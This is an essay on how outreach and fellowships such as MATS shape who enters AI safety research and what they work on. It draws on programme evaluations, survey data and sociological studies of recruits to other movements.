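About 28 of the 63 MATS fellows (44%) worked on interpretability in the winter of 2023–24, partly because Neel Nanda, the DeepMind researcher who had attended ESPR as a teenager, supervised so many of them. In a comment on MATS's report, Nanda mentioned taking 10 fellows that winter. That was more than a third of those working on interpretability. By 2026, according to MATS, Nanda had worked with about 60 of its fellows, and the programme had 527 alumni.

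Many of these people were not interpretability researchers when they arrived. Nanda told prospective applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* that five of his eight fellows in the summer of 2025 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability. They had chosen to apply to an interpretability mentor, so they presumably found the subject appealing. But the programme trained them in it, and a different mentor would probably have turned some of them into a different kind of researcher.

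Early outreach may have influenced research priorities most through cases like this. Camps and student groups seldom assign research topics, but a recruit who becomes a popular mentor can pass a topic on to dozens of others. Nanda might well have entered the field without ESPR, so the camp can't take credit for all 60.

After the winter of 2023–24, MATS decided that it had too much mechanistic interpretability, which had featured in 37% of fellows' talks. It planned to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control. Its leaders also worried that favouring one style of research could unintentionally change the makeup of the whole field, since MATS was training about 60 people at a time and they estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

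A year later, interpretability researchers were still the largest group applying to be mentors, at 24 of 87 applicants. MATS accepted 7 of them (29%), compared with 11 of the 18 who worked on oversight and control (61%). The seven received more fellows each than mentors on other topics, which brought interpretability's share back up to 23% of fellows. That was 18 people, about 10 fewer than the winter before, although the cohort was larger.

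Half of the 12 advisers did some interpretability work, so they don't seem to have simply voted for their own subject. MATS didn't say how much of the drop came from low ratings and how much from its own wish for variety. A commenter objected that outsiders could not check a chain of trust made of anonymous people, and MATS later named ten of the advisers. Several, including Nanda, were already mentors, so existing mentors had a say in choosing future ones, although MATS did not count advisers' ratings of themselves.

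### Jobs, quick experiments and funders

Newcomers might have ended up on the same topics without any programme, because those topics offered jobs, quick results or money. When MATS asked fellows in 2024 which employers they wanted at a career fair, the top three were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Akash, a commenter who worked on AI policy, thought that people want to join the AI companies because they like the research there, but also choose that research because they want to join.

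Akash also argued that fellows' interests resulted from how MATS chose its mentors and fellows. The ERA fellowship in Cambridge, for example, was giving two thirds of its places to governance and the technical work that supports it. Nanda, who admitted to bias as a DeepMind employee, replied that the career preferences made sense because interpretability fellows wanted to join the companies with leading interpretability teams, and some safety research needs direct access to the most advanced models.

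The fall in interpretability's share of MATS places gives some support to Akash's view. In the spring of 2024, interpretability was the most popular topic among both the 1,331 applicants and the 54 potential mentors whose interests MATS had data on. Its share still roughly halved within a year of MATS deciding to reduce it, which we wouldn't expect if places had simply followed newcomers' preferences.

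But MATS depends on researchers agreeing to mentor. It approached seven governance and strategy researchers for the summer of 2023, and only one was interested. For the next year's programmes it approached 25 and heard from seven more who might take part. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, thought that governance fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some might not want to be associated with the rationalist community in Berkeley. Kidd said the summer 2023 programme had turned away only about two people who wanted to mentor, so its mix of topics mostly reflected who had volunteered. By the winter of 2024–25 MATS was rejecting more than half of prospective mentors, so its own preferences had much more influence on the mix.

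Quick experiments also have an advantage. One reader of the summer 2023 results feared that MATS was favouring projects with clear, fast feedback over more neglected, speculative ones. Kidd answered that projects which "touch reality" often had the highest expected value, and that MATS also supported several unusual approaches. At the end of the 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of fellows named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in the field. Whatever the syllabus recommends, a fellow with ten weeks and a thin record has good reason to test an existing model rather than start a new theory.

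Funders have some influence before anyone applies. Kidd wrote that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders", although MATS largely agreed with those preferences and was looking for a wider range of donors. The number of fellows MATS could take also depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for the mentors.

Employers and funders partly explain what newcomers research, but their influence works mostly through the training programmes. They affect which senior researchers have the time and money to supervise, and newcomers choose among the places MATS offers with those researchers. Nobody has followed enough fellows to show how long the effect lasts. In Nanda's experience, fellows often but not always stayed with the topic they had worked on at MATS.

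### What employers say they lack

The programmes' output only partly matches what employers want, which suggests that newcomers aren't simply following jobs. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed found it hardest to hire chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who understood AI. None of these is mainly a shortage of young technical researchers, the group most of the fellowships produce.

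At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Technical organisations had plenty of talented junior candidates but too few senior people to supervise them, so they hired only candidates who could work with little help. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the same preference for people who can "own and lead work independently". In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek also points to information security, which nearly half of the AI company positions on 80,000 Hours' job board required but very few programmes taught.

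MATS sorts research talent into three types, which it introduced in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* after an earlier round of 31 interviews. Iterators run experiments quickly within an established line of research, Connectors create new lines of research, and Amplifiers manage people and projects. In late 2025 technical employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years because AI would do more of the routine experimental work.

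This preference also affects research priorities, because a field that mainly hires people to extend existing lines of research will tend to keep the priorities it has. Mentors who need help with a project have the same reason as employers to choose an Iterator. The interviewees' forecast suggests that the field is training many people for work that AI may soon take over. When a commenter asked how well the 2024 forecasts had held up, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked, though the three types still seemed useful.

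MATS stands to benefit from these conclusions, since employers who value long trials of candidates have a reason to value fellowships. Kidd said on the podcast Into AI Safety that training Amplifiers was the easiest improvement available to field-builders, and in autumn 2026 MATS acted on these conclusions by opening a track for people who want to start or run organisations.

### Where the participants went

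Four groups have tried to find out what happened to people who took a course or fellowship. They defined success differently, so the figures in the table are not a ranking.

| Programme | People counted | Later in AI safety | Judged to be there because of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's alignment course, 2022 | 342 offered a place | 123 | most of 20 |
| AI Safety Camp, fourth to sixth camps | 101 participants | 21 published for the first time | 8 |
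| MATS, first four cohorts | 72 who answered a survey | 78% | no estimate |
| Nine fellowships | 647 participants and alumni | roughly 80% | no estimate |

BlueDot read the applications of everyone it had offered a place on its course in 2022 and judged that 18 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for the same people online and surveyed them, and counted 123 working on AI safety more or less full-time. That figure includes people who dropped out of the course. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plan, and BlueDot believed most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

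If all 20 count, the course added about one in six of the alumni who were in the field by 2024. 80,000 Hours' cautious calculation for BlueDot as a whole implies a smaller share, one in eleven. At £440 a student, the course cost about £7,500 for each person added. But ChatGPT came out ten months after these people wrote down their plans, and it changed many people's minds about AI, so some of the 20 might have entered the field because of it. On the other hand, a few of the 85 might have given up without the course. A similar search for the 108 applicants BlueDot did not offer a place would have helped to show how much difference the course made.

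AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small research teams for a few weeks, and commissioned an evaluation from Arb Research. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) checked the publications of 101 participants. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had since published something besides their camp project. They then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, because they might have done so without the camp. This left eight who had plausibly changed direction.

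With only eight out of 101, chance alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The method also misses anyone who went into policy or operations and published nothing. Holton and Yagudin also sent a survey, but only 24 people replied, about a tenth of all participants. Four said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If it was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply, the rate among all participants is 1.6%.

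The evaluators settled on 5–10%, which they thought about 70% likely to be right for future camps, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed. Arb's two directors had attended the camp, and its organisers commented on a draft, but Holton investigated independently. Despite these ties, the evaluation is franker than most because it includes the 1.6% estimate.

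MATS has collected more data than anyone else in the field, mostly from surveys. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes replied to a survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The share of all alumni in the field would be about 36% if none of those who didn't reply were in it, and about 90% if all of them were. Among respondents, 78% said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but this figure doesn't show how many chose "probably".

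MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows at the start of the program what they would probably have done that winter if MATS had not existed. This question is more useful because the fellows answered it before they had any success to explain. 24% said they would have done alignment research on their own, 13% said they would have done it with a mentor, and 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment. Many of these people had already decided to enter the field, and MATS gave them better supervision.

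In a later survey with 123 replies, 32 alumni credited MATS with improving their research or technical skill, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So some of what MATS gives its fellows may affect who is hired without making them better researchers.

Christopher Clay compiled the largest dataset, using LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships. Of 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. MATS tended to come late, with 33 fellows doing another programme before it and 15 doing one afterwards. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay reports that the largest overlaps were between MATS and SPAR and between GovAI and ERA, with 13 people each. The real overlap between programmes is probably greater, because people are less likely to list less prestigious ones on LinkedIn.

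Because of this overlap, several programmes can each count the same person as a success, such as someone who took BlueDot's course, joined a SPAR project and then went to MATS. Clay also estimated that about 80% of fellows now work in AI safety, but warned that this figure came from AI tools and quick personal judgements. About 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some people in the field would count as a harm.

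### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 an evaluation specialist new to AI safety reviewed what 17 talent programmes had published about their results. They included MATS, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Kairos, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. The reviewer used AI to search for the figures and checked each one against the programme's own pages.

| What the programme had published | Programmes, out of 17 |
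|---|---|
| A comparison group or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each successful outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats alongside its main figure | 2 |

All 17 programmes score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each has the data for a near-miss comparison. Leaf, a much smaller organisation outside the review, ran one for its summer course. The reviewer found that programmes with more money tended to publish less detail. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, but didn't define such a role or explain how it had counted. AI Safety Camp, which has never had a grant from a major funder, was the only one of the 17 to commission and publish an outside assessment.

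The reviewer proposed checking whether the people each programme had accepted, and those it had narrowly rejected, were working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. Much of this information is on public profiles, so the programmes would not need another survey, but they would need applicants' consent or another sound legal basis for using their data.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into AI safety faster and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. This is a reasonable aim, but researchers could test it too, by measuring how long participants and a comparison group took to find a first job. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results, and that AI Safety Camp had sought an outside assessment because it was struggling to raise money. Other commenters answered that a funder's private analysis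 can't help applicants, other donors or rival programmes.

One commenter suggested choosing a single round of fellows by lottery from among the best applicants. Kidd objected that MATS relies on volunteer mentors who insist on picking their own fellows, and that every cohort matters when powerful AI is perhaps a few years away. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to the reviewer's proposal, which would use decisions the programmes had already made.

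A harder problem is that a near-miss comparison measures the effect only on people who barely got in. A commenter from ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, said the three best participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The study would have nobody to compare those three with. The reviewer thought such people were also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme might make more difference to those near the cut-off. Either view could be right, but a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places mostly needs to know the effect on people near the cut-off.

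An analysis by MATS (2026) suggests that applicants on either side of the cut-off may be alike enough for the method to work. Across three cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. These results have the same weakness as Yale's, because they cover only people who were admitted.

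For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers to some 2,200 applicants and put about 63 more on a waiting list. A study comparing these two groups would probably detect a difference if 70% of those with offers and half of those on the waiting list later worked in AI safety. Detecting a gap of 10 percentage points would take about four such cohorts, so smaller programmes would have to pool their data. Many of the people MATS turned away will also have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next programme on their list, not what would happen if there were no programmes.

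No study of alumni can show whether an employer would have found someone equally good. The reviewer suggested asking hiring managers who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done without the person they chose. 80,000 Hours has come closest to this, reporting 15 cases in which an organisation hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. Even if a programme adds nobody to the field, it may save employers time by identifying good candidates, and hiring managers could also estimate how much time it saves.

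The review prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The published version includes a response rate and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good has no comparison group yet but aims to include one for its next cohort. Researchers have used the near-miss method on a much larger scale to study Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in poor schools.

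## What studies of other movements found about young recruits

Sociologists and psychologists have followed young recruits to political and charitable causes since the 1930s. Several of their studies included a comparison group of similar people who did not take part, which AI safety programmes lack. The studies covered civil rights volunteers, anti-abortion activists, students at a liberal college, new teachers in poor schools and people who wanted to work for animals. Many of these recruits faced more danger or lower pay than people who enter AI safety, so the results don't apply to the field without adjustment.

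### Why some volunteers never reached Mississippi

In 1964 civil rights groups recruited hundreds of students, most of them white and from northern universities, to spend the summer registering Black voters and running schools in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and Klansmen murdered three participants that June. Some students the organisers had accepted never went.

The sociologist Doug McAdam used the application forms for this project, known as Freedom Summer, to find out why. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 people who went to Mississippi with 241 "no-shows" who withdrew. Everyone had filled in the form before the summer began, so later events couldn't have affected their answers. The form also asked applicants to name people who should receive news of their summer, so McAdam could see which applicants already knew one another.

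The people who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. The two groups differed much less in strength of belief. In a passage from his book *Freedom Summer* (1988) that appears in *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam wrote that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" to the project than the no-shows. The volunteers' ties had put them in a better position to act on their commitment.

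Belief may still matter. Everyone in the comparison had volunteered for a dangerous project, so hardly anyone can have been indifferent to civil rights. Yale's interview scores had the same limitation. McAdam thought that belief made people willing to take part, and that friends and earlier activism helped lead willing people to go to Mississippi.

These findings predict that, among students who find the arguments for AI safety convincing, those with friends in the field are the most likely to enter it. That is consistent with Georgia Tech's experience, where two of the best-known successes began with a dinner and a friendship. If so, new recruits would tend to come from the same social circles as earlier ones.

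Two differences limit the comparison with AI safety. The no-shows withdrew by choice, whereas most people who fail to get into AI safety research have applied and been turned away. Many AI safety jobs also pay well, which may draw in people who know nobody in the field. Gundelach and Toubøl surveyed 1,856 people in Denmark's refugee solidarity movement and found that different factors predicted low-risk and high-risk activism. Emotional reactions and having time to take part were among the most important predictors of low-risk activism. Joining a reading group is low-risk, so McAdam's result is probably a better guide to riskier decisions, such as leaving university or turning down a job in finance.

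### Joining before believing

McAdam's volunteers already supported civil rights when they applied. In the movement Ziad Munson studied for *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), people often formed their beliefs after they joined. He interviewed activists and non-activists in four American cities to find out why only some people who think abortion should be illegal become activists, when many others with similar backgrounds share that view. His interviews included 82 life histories of activists, according to Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* (2010).

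When they attended their first event, 23% of the activists were pro-choice and another 20% were undecided, according to a summary by Climate Advocacy Lab. If these percentages refer to the 82 life histories, about 35 people joined a movement whose central claim they did not yet accept. Most came across a pro-life organisation in ordinary life rather than by looking for a cause, often at a turning point such as a move or a new job. Their convictions grew along with their friendships there.

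Religion followed a similar pattern. Jon Shields's review of the book highlights Munson's finding that one in five activists came to their faith while joining the movement or afterwards. An outsider who saw how many activists were devout would probably have assumed that faith had brought them all in.

Munson's evidence has two weaknesses that also affect the surveys of AI safety. He relied on people's memories of what they used to think, and activists who value conversion stories may exaggerate how much they changed. He also studied only activists who had stayed, so his sample leaves out the people who visited and left. If the 35 converts came from 50 unconvinced visitors, the movement was very persuasive, but if they came from 5,000, the result was almost entirely selection. Telling these apart requires surveying people before their first event. *Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate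 Impact of College Activism* (2022), by McAdam and colleagues, surveyed one class of students for six years, starting before college and ending after it. An AI safety group could similarly ask a university's incoming students about AI before any of them had seen its stall.

Munson's account predicts that some people who now firmly believe in AI risk first came to a meeting because a roommate was going. Starting university is a turning point for almost everyone, so it is probably a good time for EA groups to recruit students, as some do. Dave Banerjee's story partly fits the account, because he adopted the prevailing view of AI after spending time among people who held it and only later asked himself why.

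However, there are now fewer ways to drift into AI safety. Harvard's club began with people who were already considering alignment research, and most of the 2022 BlueDot students who entered the field had already planned to. A new anti-abortion activist can hand out leaflets on the first day, but a new student of AI safety may spend months learning the subject before contributing anything, which leaves plenty of time to reject the arguments. Drifting in is more likely in a general EA group, where students used to arrive interested in global poverty.

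### How long new beliefs last

If joining a group changes what people believe, the change might not last after they leave. The longest test of this began at Bennington College, a small women's college in Vermont that opened in 1932. Most of its students came from wealthy Republican families, and most of its teachers supported Roosevelt's New Deal. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught there, surveyed the students over several years.

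In *Personality and Social Change* (1943), Newcomb described a poll of Bennington College students before the 1936 presidential election, in which 62% of first-years, 43% of second-years and 15% of third- and fourth-years supported the Republican candidate. Newcomb also followed individual students and saw their views change, which suggests that the difference didn't arise simply because conservative students left. Students at two nearby colleges, Williams and Skidmore, changed less between their first year and their last.

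Status seems to have been part of the reason. The students their peers chose as most worthy to represent the college tended to be less conservative than the rest, so a newcomer who wanted to belong had liberal students to copy. Many of those who stayed conservative remained close to their families.

Newcomb and colleagues found the women again around 1960, and most had kept the politics they acquired at college. Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb reported on another round of the study in *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (1991). In the 1984 election, when the women were in their sixties and early seventies, they preferred the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women their age preferred the Republican, Ronald Reagan, by a similar margin.

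These women were not randomly assigned to Bennington. Parents who sent a daughter to an experimental college may have been more open-minded than their neighbours, which would have made her easier to persuade. The women also chose their later surroundings. Those who remained liberal tended to have husbands and friends who agreed with them, and that support may be why their views lasted.

The Bennington results suggest that a student who adopts AI safety views among admired friends will probably keep them if their colleagues, friends and partner also work in the field. Someone who takes a job elsewhere should be more likely to return to their earlier views. But a reading group may have less influence than Bennington did, since it takes a couple of hours a week and Bennington surrounded its students for four years. A person can also remain a Democrat for 50 years whatever happens, whereas beliefs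 about AI include forecasts with dates, such as AI automating research by 2028, that will soon turn out to be right or wrong.

The Bennington women changed their minds at college age, which fits the impressionable-years hypothesis. This is the idea that people's attitudes change easily in late adolescence and early adulthood, then quickly become much more stable and stay that way for life. A rival hypothesis is that people become steadily more resistant to change as they age. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), Krosnick and Alwin tested both hypotheses using three American election studies in which the same people answered the same questions at different times between 1956 and 1980.

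People sometimes change their survey answers without changing their minds, because they misread a question or choose hastily between similar options. Krosnick and Alwin therefore used a statistical model to separate real change from random error, and estimated how stable attitudes were at each age. The results favoured the impressionable-years hypothesis, because the youngest adults' attitudes changed most and stability then rose quickly rather than gradually. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026), an overview of the evidence, puts the impressionable years at about 18 to 25. However, later experiments and surveys suggest that people become easier to persuade again in old age.

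These findings suggest that views about AI formed at university are more likely to last than views formed at school. The election studies interviewed people of voting age, so they can't show how easily a 15-year-old changes their mind. But a belief formed at 16 still has to last through the ages of 18 to 25, when it is most likely to change. This strengthens Peter Hurford's point that a pupil has four years of university in which to lose interest.

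But young adults may be changeable because of their circumstances rather than their age. Most of them are leaving home, making new friends and starting work, and a 40-year-old who did all three might change just as much. The surveys covered familiar political questions, on which older people have had decades to settle their views. Few people of any age had a settled opinion of advanced AI before ChatGPT, so older recruits may be more persuadable about AI than about taxes.

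### What became of the Freedom Summer volunteers

For *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), McAdam also questioned 212 Freedom Summer applicants who had gone to Mississippi and 118 who had withdrawn, to see whether the experience had changed their lives. Many people at the time believed that the activists of the 1960s had sold out and become comfortable professionals.

McAdam found little sign of this. Both the volunteers and the no-shows had been politically active before 1964, but the volunteers were far more active soon afterwards and remained more active in the long term. Those who kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active of all. Milan's *Personal costs of activism* quotes a passage from McAdam's book that describes them as "idealists in a cynical age".

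The summer also seems to have affected their private lives. Volunteers spent less of the 1960s in education than the no-shows and started full-time work later. They earned less, partly because of that later start and partly because they looked for jobs connected with activism. They married at about the same rate but divorced more often.

The no-shows are a useful but imperfect comparison group. McAdam's earlier study had found that volunteers already had more activist friends and more experience of activism, both of which would predict more activism later. The groups also differed in ways McAdam couldn't see from the forms, such as how cautious each applicant was. If he drew his follow-up respondents from the people in his earlier comparison, he reached 29% of the volunteers and 49% of the no-shows. Former activists who had lost touch with the movement may have been harder to find.

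If McAdam's findings hold for AI safety, an intense early experience can alter a whole career, and friendships formed during it do much to sustain the effect. Camps and retreats that bring the same people together every year would then matter more than a single course. But Freedom Summer volunteers who stayed in activism gave up income, which is good evidence that they still believed in the cause. Someone who has spent ten years in a well-paid AI safety job may have stayed partly for the pay, so a long career in the field is weaker evidence of lasting conviction.

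McAdam doubts that other programmes have similar effects. In his lecture *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism*, he argued that the great majority of volunteering experiences have little impact. According to Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach for America*, he thinks only very specific kinds of service have lasting civic effects. Peter Levine, in *Why the sixties wore jeans*, likewise thought that nothing could rival joining a mass movement that was the season's main national news story.

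### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

McAdam's doubt came partly from studying Teach For America, whose recruits teach for two years in schools in poor areas. He and Brandt compared people who took up a place with people who dropped out or declined, and found that civic engagement fell after the programme. But people who declined may already have had different plans or values, in which case the comparison can't isolate the effect of teaching on those who accepted.

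Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, instead compared Teach For America finalists who scored just above and just below the admission cutoff, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Starting in 2007, the program scored each finalist on how well they were likely to teach and set a cutoff for each year's intake. Applicants and interviewers did not know the cutoff, so they could not push a score just over it.

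Mo and Conn then had to work out how far the cutoff determined who became a teacher. Staff reviewed borderline cases again, so some people below the line got in and some above it did not, and about 17% of those with an offer turned it down. Crossing the line raised a finalist's chance of taking part by 24.9 percentage points. Three quarters of the people near it would therefore have ended up in the same position on either side, which dilutes any difference between the two groups. Mo and Conn corrected for this by dividing one gap by the other:

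effect of taking part = (average answer just above the line − average answer just below) ÷ (share taking part just above − share taking part just below)

Suppose that agreement with a statement is 3 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Dividing 3 by 0.249 gives an effect of about 12 points for the people whose participation depended on the cutoff. This assumes that which side of the cutoff people fall on affects their views only by affecting whether they teach. If a rejection letter made some applicants resent schools in general, the estimate would include the effect of that resentment.

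In October 2015, Mo and Conn invited 91,752 finalists from the first seven cohorts to take an online survey, and 19,332 completed it. The table shows some of the results.

| What the survey measured | Effect of taking part, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Support for the American political system | −10.4 |
| Belief that society is unfair to poor people | +9.3 |
| Racial resentment | −12.6 |
| Satisfaction with how society treats minorities | −10.6 |
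| Feeling close to Black Americans | +8.7 |
| Feeling close to elderly people | −3.5 (not significant) |

These effects are large. The fall in racial resentment equals 72% of the gap between Black and white Americans on the same questions in a 2008 national survey. The respondents had finished teaching six months to seven years earlier, and the effects showed no clear sign of fading. In Vanderbilt University's *Teach for America service leads to empathy* (2017), Mo said the results did not simply reflect the organisation "doing a great job of selecting" people with these beliefs.

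Several checks support Mo's conclusion. Finalists on the two sides of the line did not differ significantly on any of 13 background characteristics, such as age, university grades and family education. Teaching had no detectable effect on how close people felt to Christians or the elderly, as one would expect of a programme concerned with race and poverty. Teaching made people feel 19.1 points closer to Black Americans where most pupils were Black, but only 1.3 points closer elsewhere.

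Mo and Conn also looked at new teachers who had joined a few months before the survey. They had completed the organisation's intensive summer training and mixed with its staff, but had spent less than three months in a classroom. Mo and Conn found no significant effect on any of their views, and on 24 of the 26 measures the estimate was closer to zero than the full effect or was in the opposite direction. The group was too small for these results to be conclusive, but together with the results by type of school, they suggest that two years of daily work changed the teachers' views and that the organisation's instruction had little effect.

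The survey has other limits. Only 21% of the people invited completed it, and former teachers replied more often than people who had never taught, though response rates did not differ significantly at the cutoff, where the comparison is made. Former teachers also know what answers people expect from someone who has taught in a poor school, and may have given them. Mo and Conn tried to avoid this problem with a test that measures how quickly people associate light and dark faces with good and bad words. The result was in the same direction as the survey answers, but only weakly significant.

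Changes in belief didn't lead to more political activity. Former teachers were no more likely than other finalists to attend public meetings, sign petitions or work on a campaign, so McAdam's low opinion of the programme's civic effects may have been right even though his comparison was weak. The programme also had no detectable effect on which party people supported. This is relevant to critics' worry, described in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022), that its alumni represented one particular view of how to improve schools. However, an average can't show whether alumni came to agree with one another. If everyone moves 10 points in the same direction, the average changes but people disagree as much as before. Testing for homogeneity would also require comparing how widely opinions vary on each side of the admission cutoff.

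About a fifth of respondents were 25 or older when they applied. The effects on them looked similar to those on younger applicants, although the estimates were imprecise. This is mild evidence against the idea that people are especially impressionable in their early twenties. A demanding experience may change people at any age, and students may seem impressionable partly because they have more such experiences.

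Mo and Conn's results suggest that a first job or a long research fellowship in AI safety will change people's views more than an introductory course, which is more like Teach For America's summer training. Consistent with this, the founders of the group at the University of British Columbia found little change in career intentions over their course. The comparison is imperfect because Teach For America's recruits saw poverty every day and could judge for themselves whether the organization's account of inequality was right. A new AI safety researcher works with AI models but also spends most of the day among people who already share the field's concerns, so either the models or the colleagues could be the cause of any change in the researcher's views.

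AI safety programmes also have far fewer applicants near their cutoffs. They could partly make up for this by admitting everyone above the cutoff and nobody below it. Mo and Conn had to divide the gap between their two groups by 0.249, so an error of 1 point in the gap became an error of about 4 points in the estimated effect. A programme with a strict cutoff would avoid this problem if everyone it admitted accepted, and could then get the same precision from about a sixteenth as many people near the cutoff.

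### Randomised trials of career advice

Animal advocacy overlaps with EA, and its groups offer some of the same services as AI safety groups. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work improving the lives of animals, tested two of its services in randomised trials. One was a careers call of about an hour, similar to those 80,000 Hours offers. The other was an online course of about nine weeks on animal advocacy, EA and career planning, which participants finished by making a career plan.

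In each trial, the charity invited about half the applicants at random and sent the others an apology.

| | Careers call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited at random | 68 | 161 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least a tenth |
| Finished | 62 | 42 |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both halves about their attitudes, their career plans, what they had done about their careers, and how much good they expected to do. It compared everyone it had invited, including those who didn't finish the course, with everyone it had not. If it had made the common error of counting only the 42 people who finished, it would have compared the most determined quarter of the invited half with the whole of the other half.

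People invited to a call reported taking more action than the comparison group. For example, the share who had found a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher. People invited to the course were more likely than their comparison group to have changed their plans, and the share reporting small changes to their long-term career plans was about 20 percentage points higher. Attitudes hardly changed in either trial. The charity was a little disappointed, but noted that people who apply for such help may already hold the relevant views and lack only a good plan.

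The trials were too small for much confidence in these differences. Suppose that 30% of those invited to a call found a new role, compared with 20% of the others. With about 67 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost one time in five. Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of about the same size, but none was statistically significant. The charity had also predicted larger effects before the trials began.

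An even bigger problem was that many people did not complete the second survey, and more of them came from the half that had received nothing. In a comment on the results, the economist David Reinstein doubted that anyone could be confident the services had worked. Suppose the course has no effect and 20 of the 100 people in each half change their plans anyway. If 80 of those invited reply but only 50 of the others do, and everyone who changed plans replies, the measured rates will be 25% for the invited half and 40% for the uninvited half, so the course will look harmful. If instead only 5 of the 50 replies from the uninvited half come from people who changed plans, that half's rate will be 10% and the course will look very effective.

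Animal Advocacy Careers partly avoided this by looking up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which didn't require a survey response. It found the results promising, though someone had to judge how valuable each job was. Reinstein suggested repeating the exercise later with a rater who didn't know which group each person had been in, and paying people enough that nearly all would complete the survey. AI safety fellowships could adopt both ideas at modest cost.

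Animal Advocacy Careers thought the course was probably slightly better value than the calls, since each applicant for a call took about 3.5 times as much staff time. Reinstein considered this premature because people who applied for calls were already much more familiar with EA than those who applied for the course. In a review of its first five years, the charity counted 105 roles it had filled at animal advocacy organisations, but that count, unlike the trials, has no comparison group.

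If the same pattern holds in AI safety, a call or a short course will help some interested people act sooner or choose a better job, but won't change their beliefs much. But these applicants had asked for career help, so the trials can't show what happens to a student who goes to a first meeting out of curiosity. Pay also differs. People who go into animal advocacy often have to accept a modest salary, so a conversation may give them encouragement that candidates for well-paid AI safety jobs don't need.

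## How alike the community is, and how much outreach explains

People in AI safety resemble one another more in background than in belief. Most of those surveyed are young men with technical training. But in a 2026 poll of 59 of the field's leaders and thinkers, estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from 5% to 95%. Outreach could have contributed to members' similar backgrounds, the beliefs they do share, or both.

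### Gender, age, education and place

AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report that most respondents were under 30 and that men outnumbered women about nine to one. About 40% had been in the field for at least two years, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an organisation. Respondents' employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR.

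AE Studio found nearly all of its survey respondents by posting on LessWrong. People who work on AI safety at universities but never read LessWrong had little chance of seeing the survey, so its results probably make the field look more uniform than it is.

More recent figures on gender come from MATS, the research fellowship. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*

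| MATS cohort | Applicants who gave their gender | Women among them | Women among those who met the mentors' standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 517 | 24% | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| 8 | 845 | 27% | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| 9 | 700 | 29% | 21 of 68 (31%) |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 30 of 107 (28%) |

Across the four cohorts, 8.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women met the standard. MATS's selection therefore barely changed the balance between men and women, which was already uneven among applicants. The imbalance must arise earlier, perhaps in the clubs and courses that send people to MATS, or in the subjects applicants chose at 18. Only about 60% of applicants gave their gender, so the true shares could be somewhat different.

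It is unclear why women make up more than a quarter of successful MATS applicants but only about a tenth of AE Studio's respondents. Women may be more common among the newest entrants than among established researchers, they may leave the field sooner, or LessWrong may have few female readers. MATS also recorded applicants' race, but could not draw firm conclusions because the groups were too small and too many answers were missing.

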